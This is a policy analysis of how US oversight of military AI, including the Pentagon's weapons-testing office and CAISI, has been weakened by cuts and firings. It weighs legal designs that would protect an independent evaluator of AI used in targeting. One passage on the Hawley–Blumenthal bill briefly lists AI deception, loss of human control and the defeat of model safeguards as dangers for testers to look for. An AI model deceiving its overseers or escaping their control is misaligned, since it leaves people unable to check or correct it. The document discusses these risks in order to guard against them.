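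Sources disagree on how large the office was before the cuts. A defence official counted 94 people, 82 of them civilians. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of them were filled. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that Congress requested after the cuts, adds up to only 89, possibly because it omits some categories of post.

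| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress paused layoffs across the government that November, and by then the office had regained 15 posts. The cyber team almost recovered, but the land warfare team still had only about a quarter of its former posts in January 2026.

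### What the office lost

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because the military cancelled or merged some programmes and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Despite the shorter list, the action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. These officers have an interest in a larger office, but they also know best how much work they can do.

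The office also lost standing when Hegseth's order removed all but one of its senior executives. They had dealt with the military's programme leaders on roughly equal terms and had provided continuity when directors changed. A lower-ranking action officer may find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate.

Two other losses directly affected classified work. IDA manages the Defense Department's raw test data, and when its contract stopped, DOT&E's staff had no proper access to those data for about two months. Many of them were covering for dismissed colleagues at the time. The office also gave up some of the secure rooms where staff can read and discuss classified material, and without such rooms a legal right to see every record is less useful.

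Congress had tried to prevent careless staff cuts. GAO has explained that, under a 2021 amendment to Title 10, the Secretary may not reduce the civilian workforce without first analysing effects such as the change in workload. If Hegseth had such an analysis, the department had not given it to Congress by May 2026, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published that August. In their letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the studies behind the order. The department had already acknowledged that DOGE took part in the internal review.

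After the cuts, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties and to hire research centres. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not complying. The rule is weak because the Secretary who cut the office also prepares the request and can say that 45 people are enough.

### What this means for AI-enabled programmes

The public evidence about AI is mostly indirect. GAO's breakdown shows teams for air, naval, land, space and cyber work but none for AI, which could appear in any of their programmes. DOT&E has written that the department must recruit people with AI skills to test modern systems, along with software engineers, data analysts, and space and cyber specialists. Dismissing two-thirds of the civilian staff makes that expertise difficult to build.

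In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade wrote that testers must learn to evaluate AI and could use it to speed up their own work. He also wrote that the office had kept its independence. The report has ten entries on department-wide programmes, including the F-35 fighter and an older command-and-control system, but none on Maven. DOT&E may have reviewed Maven in secret or left it to other testers, so the omission does not prove that Maven went without independent testing. But readers cannot learn from those entries whether the military's most widely used AI system works as commanders believe.

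AI programmes may also avoid the office's strongest power, which is to hold back full production. That power works for a missile because the military tests a few before buying hundreds. But developers can send software to every command in a day and change it again a week later. Unless the law sets another point by which testing must finish, such as the first operational use or a major update, the director may never have a decision to delay.

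Many new systems also take a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips much of the usual process for buying weapons. DOT&E's staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid realistic testing. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes and classified ones. Maven's successors could easily be both.

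### The missing test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to POGO, the Defense Department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Warren and Norcross replied that all the reports were unclassified. They objected that the public needs the reports to judge whether expensive weapons are safe and effective, an objection that *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covered.

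Removing the links did little to stop a foreign intelligence service and mostly hindered ordinary readers, because the files were still on the same website in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses. DOT&E's staff already had to keep secrets out of the public versions, though someone could still use 25 years of reports to piece together the weaknesses of American weapons, and AI tools make that easier. POGO has since posted its own copies.

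The law is less clear than the critics suggest. Title 10 requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of the annual report, and another provision requires the department to make reports to Congress public. The department could argue that files still on its website are public even if no page links to them. That argument would fail if the department deleted the files or stopped producing the unclassified version.

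### The Defense IG, GAO and the research centres

The Defense IG could do some of what DOT&E can no longer do. In 2022 the IG's office published an evaluation of how the department managed contracts for Project Maven, the programme behind today's system. But Trump's firing of Robert Storch may make his successors cautious. The Secretary may also forbid audits involving operational plans or intelligence, both of which Maven handles.

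GAO is freer to criticise the Secretary, as its audit of DOT&E shows, but it too can have difficulty getting intelligence records. It can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not over foreign intelligence activities that the president has designated. If officials described part of an AI system as such an activity, GAO might have to rely on their cooperation to see the records.

GAO also cannot make the Defense Department act. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on testing policy, including that programmes involve testers early and keep asking users for feedback. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that neither the department nor the armed services had addressed any of them. Eight months is a short time to change military policy, but AI developers can replace a model several times in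 that period.

IDA was the easiest of the five to stop, because its work for DOT&E depended on a contract and could be ended without removing IDA's president or persuading Congress to change a law. A research centre can hire AI specialists more easily than a government office can, but the agency that pays for its work also decides which secret data it sees. GAO suggested that the Defense Department might build its own store of test data so that DOT&E would not lose access whenever a contract stops.

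### CAISI's changes of leader and name

CAISI has the most relevant expertise but the weakest legal position. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has funded it but never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop. A Commerce Secretary can therefore rewrite its mission without a change in the law. In March 2026, the standards agency that houses CAISI listed aims that included spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and secure deployment (NIST, 2026). Independent testing of the government's own systems was not on the list.

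The centre had at least three heads in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. It then appointed Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and had since worked at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned by 20 July. Arvind Raman became acting director while also running NIST, a job he had started only on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The centre's director does not need Senate confirmation, so the Vacancies Act's 210-day limit does not apply and an acting director can stay indefinitely.

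By November the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing the centre's reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, who did not want to be named, said the White House had recently asked for the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about this account, which comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

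Being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, as some people think. Its budget is only about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than 3 per cent of what DOT&E had before the cuts. But the privacy board's first members worked close to the president, and White House staff rewrote their report. CAISI's staff have less protection than those members had, because no law requires them to report to Congress.

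Other changes have made it harder for outsiders to judge the centre's work. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the Commerce Department also removed an explicit ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026). Wyden was mainly worried about the census, but he also named NIST among the bodies whose work the public relies on.

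CAISI has little formal power over AI companies either. Under Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Companies do not necessarily publish everything an evaluator finds, so CAISI may have contributed more than these documents show.

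Even a much stronger CAISI would cover only part of military AI. Testing a commercial model cannot show what happens when a contractor connects it to drone footage and a tired officer has one minute to decide whether to accept its suggestion.

### Bills to put CAISI in law

Several bills would establish CAISI in law. In February 2026 Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced one that would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards and work with the national laboratories to create facilities for testing AI (Senator Young's office, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). A statute would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to abolish the centre, but would not by itself protect the people who run it.

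The House science committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, and that the committee's Republican chair wanted more. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. PolicyRisk notes that the section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, that section would lapse during fiscal 2032, the last year for which the bill authorises money.

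A more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The Secretary could also dismiss the director at will, unless the law specified otherwise. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would have NIST's director set up the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, so NIST would not have to create it without an appropriation.

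### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much more powerful evaluator in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Department to set up a classified AI testing programme within 90 days. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

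The testers would look for dangers such as deception by an AI system, loss of human control and use by foreign adversaries. They would try to defeat a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and arrange independent outside assessments where feasible. The developer would receive a formal report. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes an analysis of the test results, and would have to update the plan at least once a year.

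The bill does not mention a director, so it has no rules for appointing, removing or temporarily replacing one. It creates no board and therefore has no quorum requirement. It authorises no specific sum and does not protect staff from dismissal. The Secretary would control all of these matters. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A Secretary who disliked the programme could weaken it without breaking the law. Developers would have to take part and supply what the Secretary requested, but they would not have to pass any test. If the Secretary requested very little and assigned only three people to the work, companies could comply and release their models almost untested. Hawley and Blumenthal guarded against one kind of interference by requiring Congress to approve, by law, any change the Secretary made to which systems the bill covers. They could have required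 the same approval for large staff cuts.

The bill would also leave out much of military AI. It covers developers that make systems for interstate or foreign commerce, which would probably include a company selling a large model to the Defense Department. But it gives the testers no right to examine the department's own systems or how a military unit has configured a model. Models below the computing threshold would also be exempt, although a small model that identifies targets could do great harm.

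Adding a clause that restricts the president's power to remove the evaluator's head might not help. Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluator could demand documents from private companies and keep their products off the market, so the clause would probably be unconstitutional under *Slaughter* if the head answered directly to the president.

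## Which protections could hold for a cleared AI evaluator

Congress can no longer count on a for-cause clause to protect the head of a powerful agency, so a cleared AI evaluator would need other defences. Three days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the Congressional Research Service listed tools that Congress still has. Congress can take powers away from an agency, break it up and divide its work among others, or require Senate confirmation for more officials. It can also make an agency follow procedures before acting, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote, though these may leave the agency slow or unable to act.

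The service was writing about regulators, where a quorum rule that stops the agency from acting also restrains the president who controls it. The same rule does not protect a watchdog, because a president who dislikes scrutiny loses nothing when the watchdog stops work. A procedural rule would protect an evaluator better if it applied to the military system under test, so that the armed forces could not use the system until the evaluator had finished evaluating it. That option is the most promising but has the most serious drawbacks. The others are easier to judge because events in 2025 and 2026 have already tested most of them.

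### An office in the legislative branch

An evaluator inside GAO, or in an agency built like it, would avoid several of the attacks of 2025. CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard* explains that only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause. OMB does not control the release of GAO's money. Vacancies do little harm because the outgoing comptroller general chooses an acting successor from GAO's staff. According to GAO's *Comptroller General* page, Orice Williams Brown has held the full powers of the office since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and she keeps them until the Senate confirms a new comptroller general.

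In return, an evaluator based in the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not give orders, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 deficit law had the comptroller general, who heads GAO, work out spending cuts that the president then had to order exactly as specified. Seven justices found this unconstitutional. Five of them reasoned that Congress controls any officer it can remove, and that Congress may write laws but not carry them out. Congress needed a cause to remove the comptroller general, but the five reasoned that it could stretch words like "inefficiency" to cover almost any disagreement. A GAO-based evaluator could therefore test a targeting system and tell Congress that it fails, but could not forbid a commander to use it.

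The law at issue in *Bowsher* is also a useful drafting model, because Congress had expected a challenge and included a fallback under which a joint committee would put the cuts to a vote in Congress. The fallback took effect when the justices struck out the comptroller general's role. Without a fallback, a court has to guess which part of an unconstitutional arrangement to save. Reid (2026) notes in the legal commentary *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* that Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Sotomayor discussed this choice at the *Slaughter* argument. A court could strike out either an official's protection from removal or the official's powers, and leave the other in place. An evaluator's charter should state which one Congress would rather lose.

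GAO's weak point is the appointment of its head, the comptroller general. The president nominates the comptroller general for a 15-year term, normally after a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people. In the last two searches, all ten members supported the eventual nominee, according to a letter from America Labs (2026) and other groups. The most recent search took more than a year, but in November 2026 the members had 24 hours to suggest names, according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026). On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB.

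GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money, and in September it objected to the cancellation of $810 million (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead GAO, works for the White House budget office, which withholds the money. He would take over the agency that rules on whether the withholding is legal. He told senators that he would not be "a stooge". A Senate committee approved him by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate had not yet voted, and Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a planned single vote on a batch of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

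A long, secure term protects whoever holds it. If the Senate confirms a partisan head of GAO in December 2026, the next president cannot undo the choice, and Congress may have to keep that person until 2041. A long, secure term would protect a partisan AI evaluator in the same way. In a letter that Bracken quotes, 540 former GAO employees warned that career staff might keep producing rigorous work but lose the credibility that makes it useful.

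Congress could appoint the evaluator's head itself, as America Labs and its allies want. *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, likewise objects that presidential nomination gives the executive branch a role in Congress's own watchdog. *Bowsher* does not prevent Congress from making the appointment so long as the evaluator only tests and reports. The law would have to require votes from both parties, because a majority in Congress can pick a partisan too.

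### The Copyright Office dispute

Shira Perlmutter's case shows why placing an office in the legislative branch is not enough to protect its head from the president. Perlmutter heads the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. Only the Librarian of Congress may appoint or remove her, but the president appoints the Librarian. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, and named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche acting Librarian. Trump ordered Perlmutter's firing two days after Hayden's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Asks Supreme Court to Let Him Fire Copyright Office Chief*.

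Two of three appeals judges let copyright chief Shira Perlmutter stay in her job in September 2025, after a district judge had twice refused to help her (Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025)). According to SCOTUSblog, they reasoned that the president had no direct authority to fire her and that his choice of an acting Librarian of Congress was probably ineffective. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, answered that the Library is part of the executive branch whatever Congress calls it.

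On 30 June 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to suspend the order that keeps Perlmutter in office, but said this was not a ruling on the merits (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026). Both sides have since gone back to the appeals court. Perlmutter was still in charge when she filed her brief on 31 August (Robertson, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*, 2026). The administration has argued that the Court's protection of Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve does not extend to Perlmutter (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

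So far she has kept her job because Trump skipped a step. To replace her lawfully, he probably needs a Senate-confirmed Librarian. Reid points out that the new Librarian could then dismiss her on the first day. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would close this route by having a bipartisan congressional commission appoint the Librarian and by ending the Librarian's authority over the Copyright Office.

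An evaluator in the legislative branch should therefore have no superior whom the president can fire, and it should do no executive work. Reid thinks Perlmutter's duties in making rules and deciding small copyright claims count against her after *Slaughter*, and an evaluator that also licensed AI developers would have the same problem.

### Appointment by a department head or a court

Perlmutter's case also suggests a protection for an evaluator in the executive branch. Congress could let a department head appoint the evaluator and allow only a Senate-confirmed head, not an acting one, to dismiss them. A president who wanted a quick dismissal would then need the Senate's help. Reid argues that this kind of arrangement is safer than a for-cause clause, because the Constitution expressly allows Congress to let department heads appoint inferior officers.

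At the Pentagon, however, this layer would offer little protection. The department usually has a confirmed Secretary, and Pete Hegseth needed nobody's permission to cut the weapons-testing office. Congress could give this role to the head of another department, but that person would have less authority to make the armed services hand over a system.

Judges, rather than the president, could appoint the evaluator, as they did the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson*. The president could then neither install an ally nor leave the post empty. The executive branch could still dismiss the evaluator, and the "good cause" limit on dismissal that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Morrison* may not survive a new challenge.

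A more immediate problem is that a court's appointee would need a security clearance, and a Secretary who objected to the court's choice could decline to grant it. Judges also have no special skill in choosing people to test software, and they might later have to hear a lawsuit about the person they picked.

### Vacancies and standing delegations

Vacancies are the easiest threat to prepare for. A board's charter could let members serve until the Senate confirms their successors, so that a president could not shut down the board by letting members' terms expire. For an evaluator with a single head, GAO's rule for choosing an acting successor is even better. GAO went more than two years without a permanent head before each of its last two appointments, and it kept issuing reports.

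A standing delegation would apply when nobody is left in charge. The law would require the senior career official to finish every open evaluation, start new ones from a fixed list, and send the results to Congress. The privacy board has a similar arrangement under its own policy, but a statute could omit that policy's two restrictions, which let one remaining member veto any staff report and prohibit new projects.

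Critics would object that this delegation leaves career staff running a secret inquiry with no appointed official to answer for it. That objection is serious for an agency that gives orders but weaker for testers, because the Secretary of Defense still decides what to do with their findings. The larger weakness is that delegation requires enough staff to do the work. Hegseth cut the testing office to 30 civilians, and a charter that delegates work to a team of four does not accomplish much. Congress could set a minimum number of testers by law, which would be cruder than Title 10's requirement of "sufficient" staff but much easier to enforce.

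### Money that is hard to withhold

Funding with no expiry date remains available after a long delay by OMB, but OMB still shut down the inspectors general's council, which had such funding.

Congress could pass a law that automatically releases a fourth of the evaluator's appropriation on the first day of each quarter unless Congress votes otherwise. This would take the apportionment decision away from OMB. Appropriators might dislike it because an evaluator with guaranteed money would have less reason to listen to them and would be harder to correct if it were badly run. Limiting the guarantee to three years would be a reasonable compromise.

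AI evaluations could also be funded the way existing law funds weapons tests. Under the rules summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, the money for an operational test comes from the budget of the programme under test, so an official who wanted to cut funding for the test would have to take it from the weapon programme. This arrangement would cover ranges, data and computing, but the evaluator's salaries would still come from its own budget.

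### Reports that leave automatically

A finished report is fairly safe under current law. Inspectors general can get an urgent finding to Congress within seven days, and the committees receive the weapons-testing director's report in the same form as the Secretary does. These rules don't protect unfinished work, so if the president fires the evaluator in the tenth month of an eleven-month test, there is no report to send to Congress.

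The charter could require the evaluator's computer system to send the armed services and intelligence committees a short report every 30 days, listing tests requested, tests completed, records refused and staff in post. If testing stopped, the committees would see it in the next report. Such reports would have been useful for the intelligence employee's complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, which took about eight months to reach Congress.

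Raw results can mislead, though. A model may fail badly in the second week because somebody connected the wrong data feed, and a leaked list would then damage a sound programme. Testers might also write less candidly if they knew every note would reach a committee. Sending the committee only counts and dates, and keeping the results for the final report, would avoid most of these problems, but it would not force members to read the lists.

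### Several evaluators and outside laboratories

Congress could also divide the work, for example among the weapons-testing office, GAO and an outside laboratory. If a president had a 30 per cent chance of disabling each of the three evaluators in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing all three that year would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent.

However, the risks are linked, because one decision can affect many offices. In January 2025 the White House dismissed inspectors general in 13 departments in one evening, and a single OMB decision later took down the websites of 28 offices. If each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of being lost separately, a 20 per cent chance of one order that removes them all raises the chance of losing all three to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³, or about 22 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on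 them. A second evaluator helps mainly if it depends on different people for its money, appointments and access. Three offices that all need the Defense Department's permission to read the same classified network could lose access together.

Using several evaluators would also cost more, and the department could take its systems to the most lenient one. The law should specify which evaluator's report counts and have the others check that report.

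The president cannot fire the staff of outside laboratories, which is a clear advantage. But the Defense Department ended the contractors' work for its testing office with seven days' notice. Congress could require 180 days' notice to the committees before anyone ends such a contract, and let the laboratory keep its copy of the test data in the meantime. It could also place the contract with an agency other than the one that owns the system.

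The laboratory's own staff also need to be independent. Few people both understand advanced models and hold clearances, and many of them work for developers. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement that brings cleared specialists from Anthropic, an AI company, into the NSA to help evaluate and secure commercial models. That may be a good way to find flaws, but such people should not judge their own employer's product. Title 10 already bars contractor employees who worked on a weapon from running its operational tests. An AI evaluator needs the same rule, even if it slows hiring.

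### Making deployment wait for the evaluation

None of these protections imposes consequences on the president for disabling the evaluator. When Trump removed three members of the privacy board, the surveillance programmes they reviewed carried on as before. Congress could reverse this by making the use of a military AI system depend on a completed evaluation, so that firing the evaluator would stop the system.

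Conventional weapons already have a rule like this. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until its operational testing is complete. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) specifies that nobody in the department may make the final decision to go further until the director of testing has sent the Secretary a report and the defence committees have received it. The Secretary may comment on the report but not change it. A separate provision, published by GovInfo, holds back missiles and munitions until realistic lethality tests are complete, and also covers some upgrades of existing weapons.

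A Secretary must have the director's report before buying the weapon, but may buy it even if the report is damning. This distinction matters for AI because an evaluator that could forbid deployment would face the constitutional objections to a veto. If the evaluator only has to finish its tests before deployment, the Secretary keeps the decision. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. A duty to test before use looks like such a rule, although government lawyers would surely reply that Congress cannot set conditions on how a commander in chief uses his weapons.

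The existing rule is tied to the production decision, so it would need a new trigger for software, which has no production line. If the department puts a weapon into operational use before the production decision, the 2019 text requires a report but does not delay the use. An AI rule would have to apply to the use itself. It might bar any unit from relying on a covered system in operations until the evaluator has tested that version, with the data and settings the unit will have, and has sent its report to the Secretary and the committees.

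The rule should define "covered" systems by what they do, such as recommending targets or ranking threats. If it defined them by category of programme, officials could avoid it by reclassifying a system, much as the armed services can avoid realistic testing by choosing a faster buying route. Systems already in use need their own deadline. Without one, the rule would not affect Maven until its next major change, and a president could disable the evaluator before then without consequence.

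The law should also define a completed evaluation. Under Title 10, tests based only on computer models, simulations or documents do not count as operational tests. A similar minimum for AI could require people who did not build the system to run trials with ordinary military users and realistic data.

Such a rule gives people who want the system a reason to support the evaluator too. If OMB withheld the testers' salaries, a general waiting for a planning tool and the company selling it would complain to the White House. By contrast, when OMB closed the inspectors general's council, the pressure to reverse the decision came mainly from two senators.

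A testing rule has to be in a statute to hold. In January 2026 Hegseth, whose department the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that created a board to remove obstacles. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), those obstacles include testing and certification, and the board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that testing barriers "are now treated as operational risks". The board meets monthly and could waive a testing rule that exists only in a department directive.

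Directives are also easy to rewrite. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced in June that the Secretary would update the policy on autonomy in weapon systems. According to Small Wars Journal, the update, due within 90 days, might relax standards for lower-risk systems and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones.

Enforcement would be difficult because few people would know about a secret system or be able to sue over its use. Congress could write the rule as a spending limit that denies money for operating an untested version. Finance officials and contractors would then have to ask for the report before they paid a bill.

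### What the wait would cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. The January strategy calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes its instruction that this "shall be a primary procurement criterion". Suppose a company releases a model every 30 days and an evaluation takes 90. An evaluator with one team could test only every third release. Each tested model would be 90 days old when its report arrived and it entered service, and 180 days old when the next tested model replaced it. Three teams working in rotation could test every release, which would keep the model in service between 90 and 120 days old.

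Delaying an update can also kill people, because an older model may miss an incoming missile that a newer one would have detected, or contain a security flaw the developer has already fixed. The rule should therefore let urgent security repairs through at once, with testing afterwards, and require a full evaluation only for a new model, a new task or a new source of data. Officials would be tempted to call every change a repair, so GAO could audit a sample of those decisions each year without taking part in them.

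A small evaluator would also become a bottleneck. The remaining staff at the Pentagon's testing office already report a heavier workload after Hegseth's cuts. If Congress added AI without adding staff, the backlog would grow and the evaluator would be blamed for it. A Secretary could also create a backlog by cutting staff, then cite it as a reason to abolish the rule.

The June memorandum orders the rapid adoption of advanced models, but it also requires officials to make sure that systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". Somebody has to check that before a unit relies on a system, though people can reasonably disagree about how long the check should take.

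Any such law would also need a wartime waiver. The military used Maven heavily in the first days of the war with Iran, and no Congress would make a commander wait three months for a report at such a time. But a broad waiver would make the rule ineffective, so the law could require the Secretary to sign each waiver personally, for one system at a time, and send it to the committees within two days. Each waiver would expire after 60 days, and testing would continue while it was in force.

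Two waivers provide enough time for a 90-day evaluation. If the Secretary needs a third, something has gone wrong with the testing, and Congress could require its own vote before allowing one. A president might ignore the limit during a war, as Trump ignored the notice rule in peacetime. But Congress would already have received two written warnings, more than it received before Trump removed the inspectors general.

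The third drawback is that if only a quorum of a board can complete an evaluation, anyone who can prevent a quorum can veto the system. On a five-member board with a quorum of three and two empty seats, a single absent member is enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can defeat a quorum by refusing to confirm nominees. Senators who opposed military AI, or who wanted something unrelated from the president, could hold up a missile-warning system without voting on it. A supermajority rule would make this worse, since two members could block a report that needed four votes out of five.

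Congress could prevent a deadlock by naming a backup laboratory in the law, which would take over the test and the report if the main evaluator made no progress for 60 days. Letting the system go ahead if no report arrived within, say, 120 days would also prevent a deadlock, but it would bring back the original problem, because a president could fire the evaluator and wait. GAO would be a risky choice for evaluator. If the comptroller general could hold up a deployment by not finishing a report, a court might see this as an officer of Congress controlling the armed forces, which *Bowsher* forbids.

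A single head with an automatic successor avoids the quorum problem. This design is probably better than a board for an evaluator whose report clears a system for release, even though a board is harder for one president to fill with allies.

### Four evaluators under attack

Four hypothetical evaluators each have 40 cleared testers and need another 90 days to finish testing a system that helps officers choose targets. The first has a single head whom the president may remove after 30 days' notice. The second is a five-member board with a quorum of three, the third is an office in the legislative branch with GAO's rules, and the fourth is a laboratory under contract to the Defense Department. No rule yet requires deployment to wait until testing is finished.

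Each attack happens separately on the first day, and the example makes these assumptions:

- No court gives relief within the year, and the Senate confirms nobody.
- In the firing case, the president ignores the notice rule and dismisses everyone he legally can from the top of the evaluator, except that he leaves two board members in place. After 30 days he replaces the single head's deputy with an acting head he prefers, whom he also nominates.
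- In the vacancy case, the single head, the legislative office's head and the laboratory's president all leave, and three board members reach the end of their terms. The president nominates nobody. An acting single head may serve for 210 days, board members may stay for one year, and final reports need the signature of a head or acting head.
- In the funding case, OMB withholds the evaluator's money for the whole year, and the Defense Department ends the laboratory's contract with seven days' notice. Congress keeps funding its own office.
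- In the clearance case, the executive branch revokes the clearance of everyone on the test and clears no replacements.

| Attack | After | Single head | Five-member board | Legislative office | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 30 days | Deputy continues the test | Staff continue the test | Continues the test | Continues the test |
| | 1 year | President's choice decides whether to issue a report | Staff report, if both members agree; no new tests | Report sent; new tests | Report sent; new tests |
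| Vacancy | 30 days | Deputy continues the test | Full board continues the test | Acting head continues the test | Trustees' choice continues the test |
| | 1 year | Report sent; nobody can sign another | Report sent; no quorum for new tests | Report sent; new tests | Report sent; new tests |
| Withheld funds | 30 days | Can only warn Congress | Can only warn Congress | Continues the test | No access to the system |
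| | 1 year | No report; many testers gone | No report; many testers gone | Report sent; new tests | No report; testers on other work |
| Revoked clearances | 30 days | Can warn Congress; no secret tests | Can warn Congress; no secret tests | Can warn Congress; no secret tests | Can warn its customer; no secret tests |
| | 1 year | No report | No report | No report | No report |

The legislative office delivers its report under three of the four attacks, and the laboratory under two. The single head and the board are certain to deliver one only after an ordinary vacancy, and even then they cannot evaluate the next system. Revoking clearances stops all four institutions, so choosing a different one does not protect against that attack.

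Some of the example's assumptions are harsh on the single head and the board. OMB released part of the council's money after seven weeks, and Perlmutter won her court order in less than four months. With a shorter interruption, the single head and the board could still finish their reports, though late. Other assumptions favor the legislative office. The example assumes that an acting head from the office's own staff runs it for the whole year, whereas in December 2026 the Senate was considering a White House official to head GAO. It also assumes that the Defense Department lets the office see the system, although Krawzak reports that the administration already argues GAO has no authority over the executive branch.

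If the law forbids using the targeting system until the evaluation is complete, the system stays off in every case where the table shows no report. The president can then restore the money or the clearances, give the test to the backup laboratory, or sign waivers until they run out. Even an attack on clearances, which none of the four institutions could resist alone, could therefore block the president's own use of the system.

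The rule does not help in the first year after a single head is fired, because an acting head of the president's choosing can sign a thin report and release the system. A president who wants the system will therefore have less reason to deprive the evaluator of resources and more reason to take it over. To make a takeover harder, Congress could have every report and its test data sent to the legislative office, which would check within 60 days whether the required trials had taken place. The office could not block the system, but if the evaluation was a sham, it could tell Congress in time to cut off the money.
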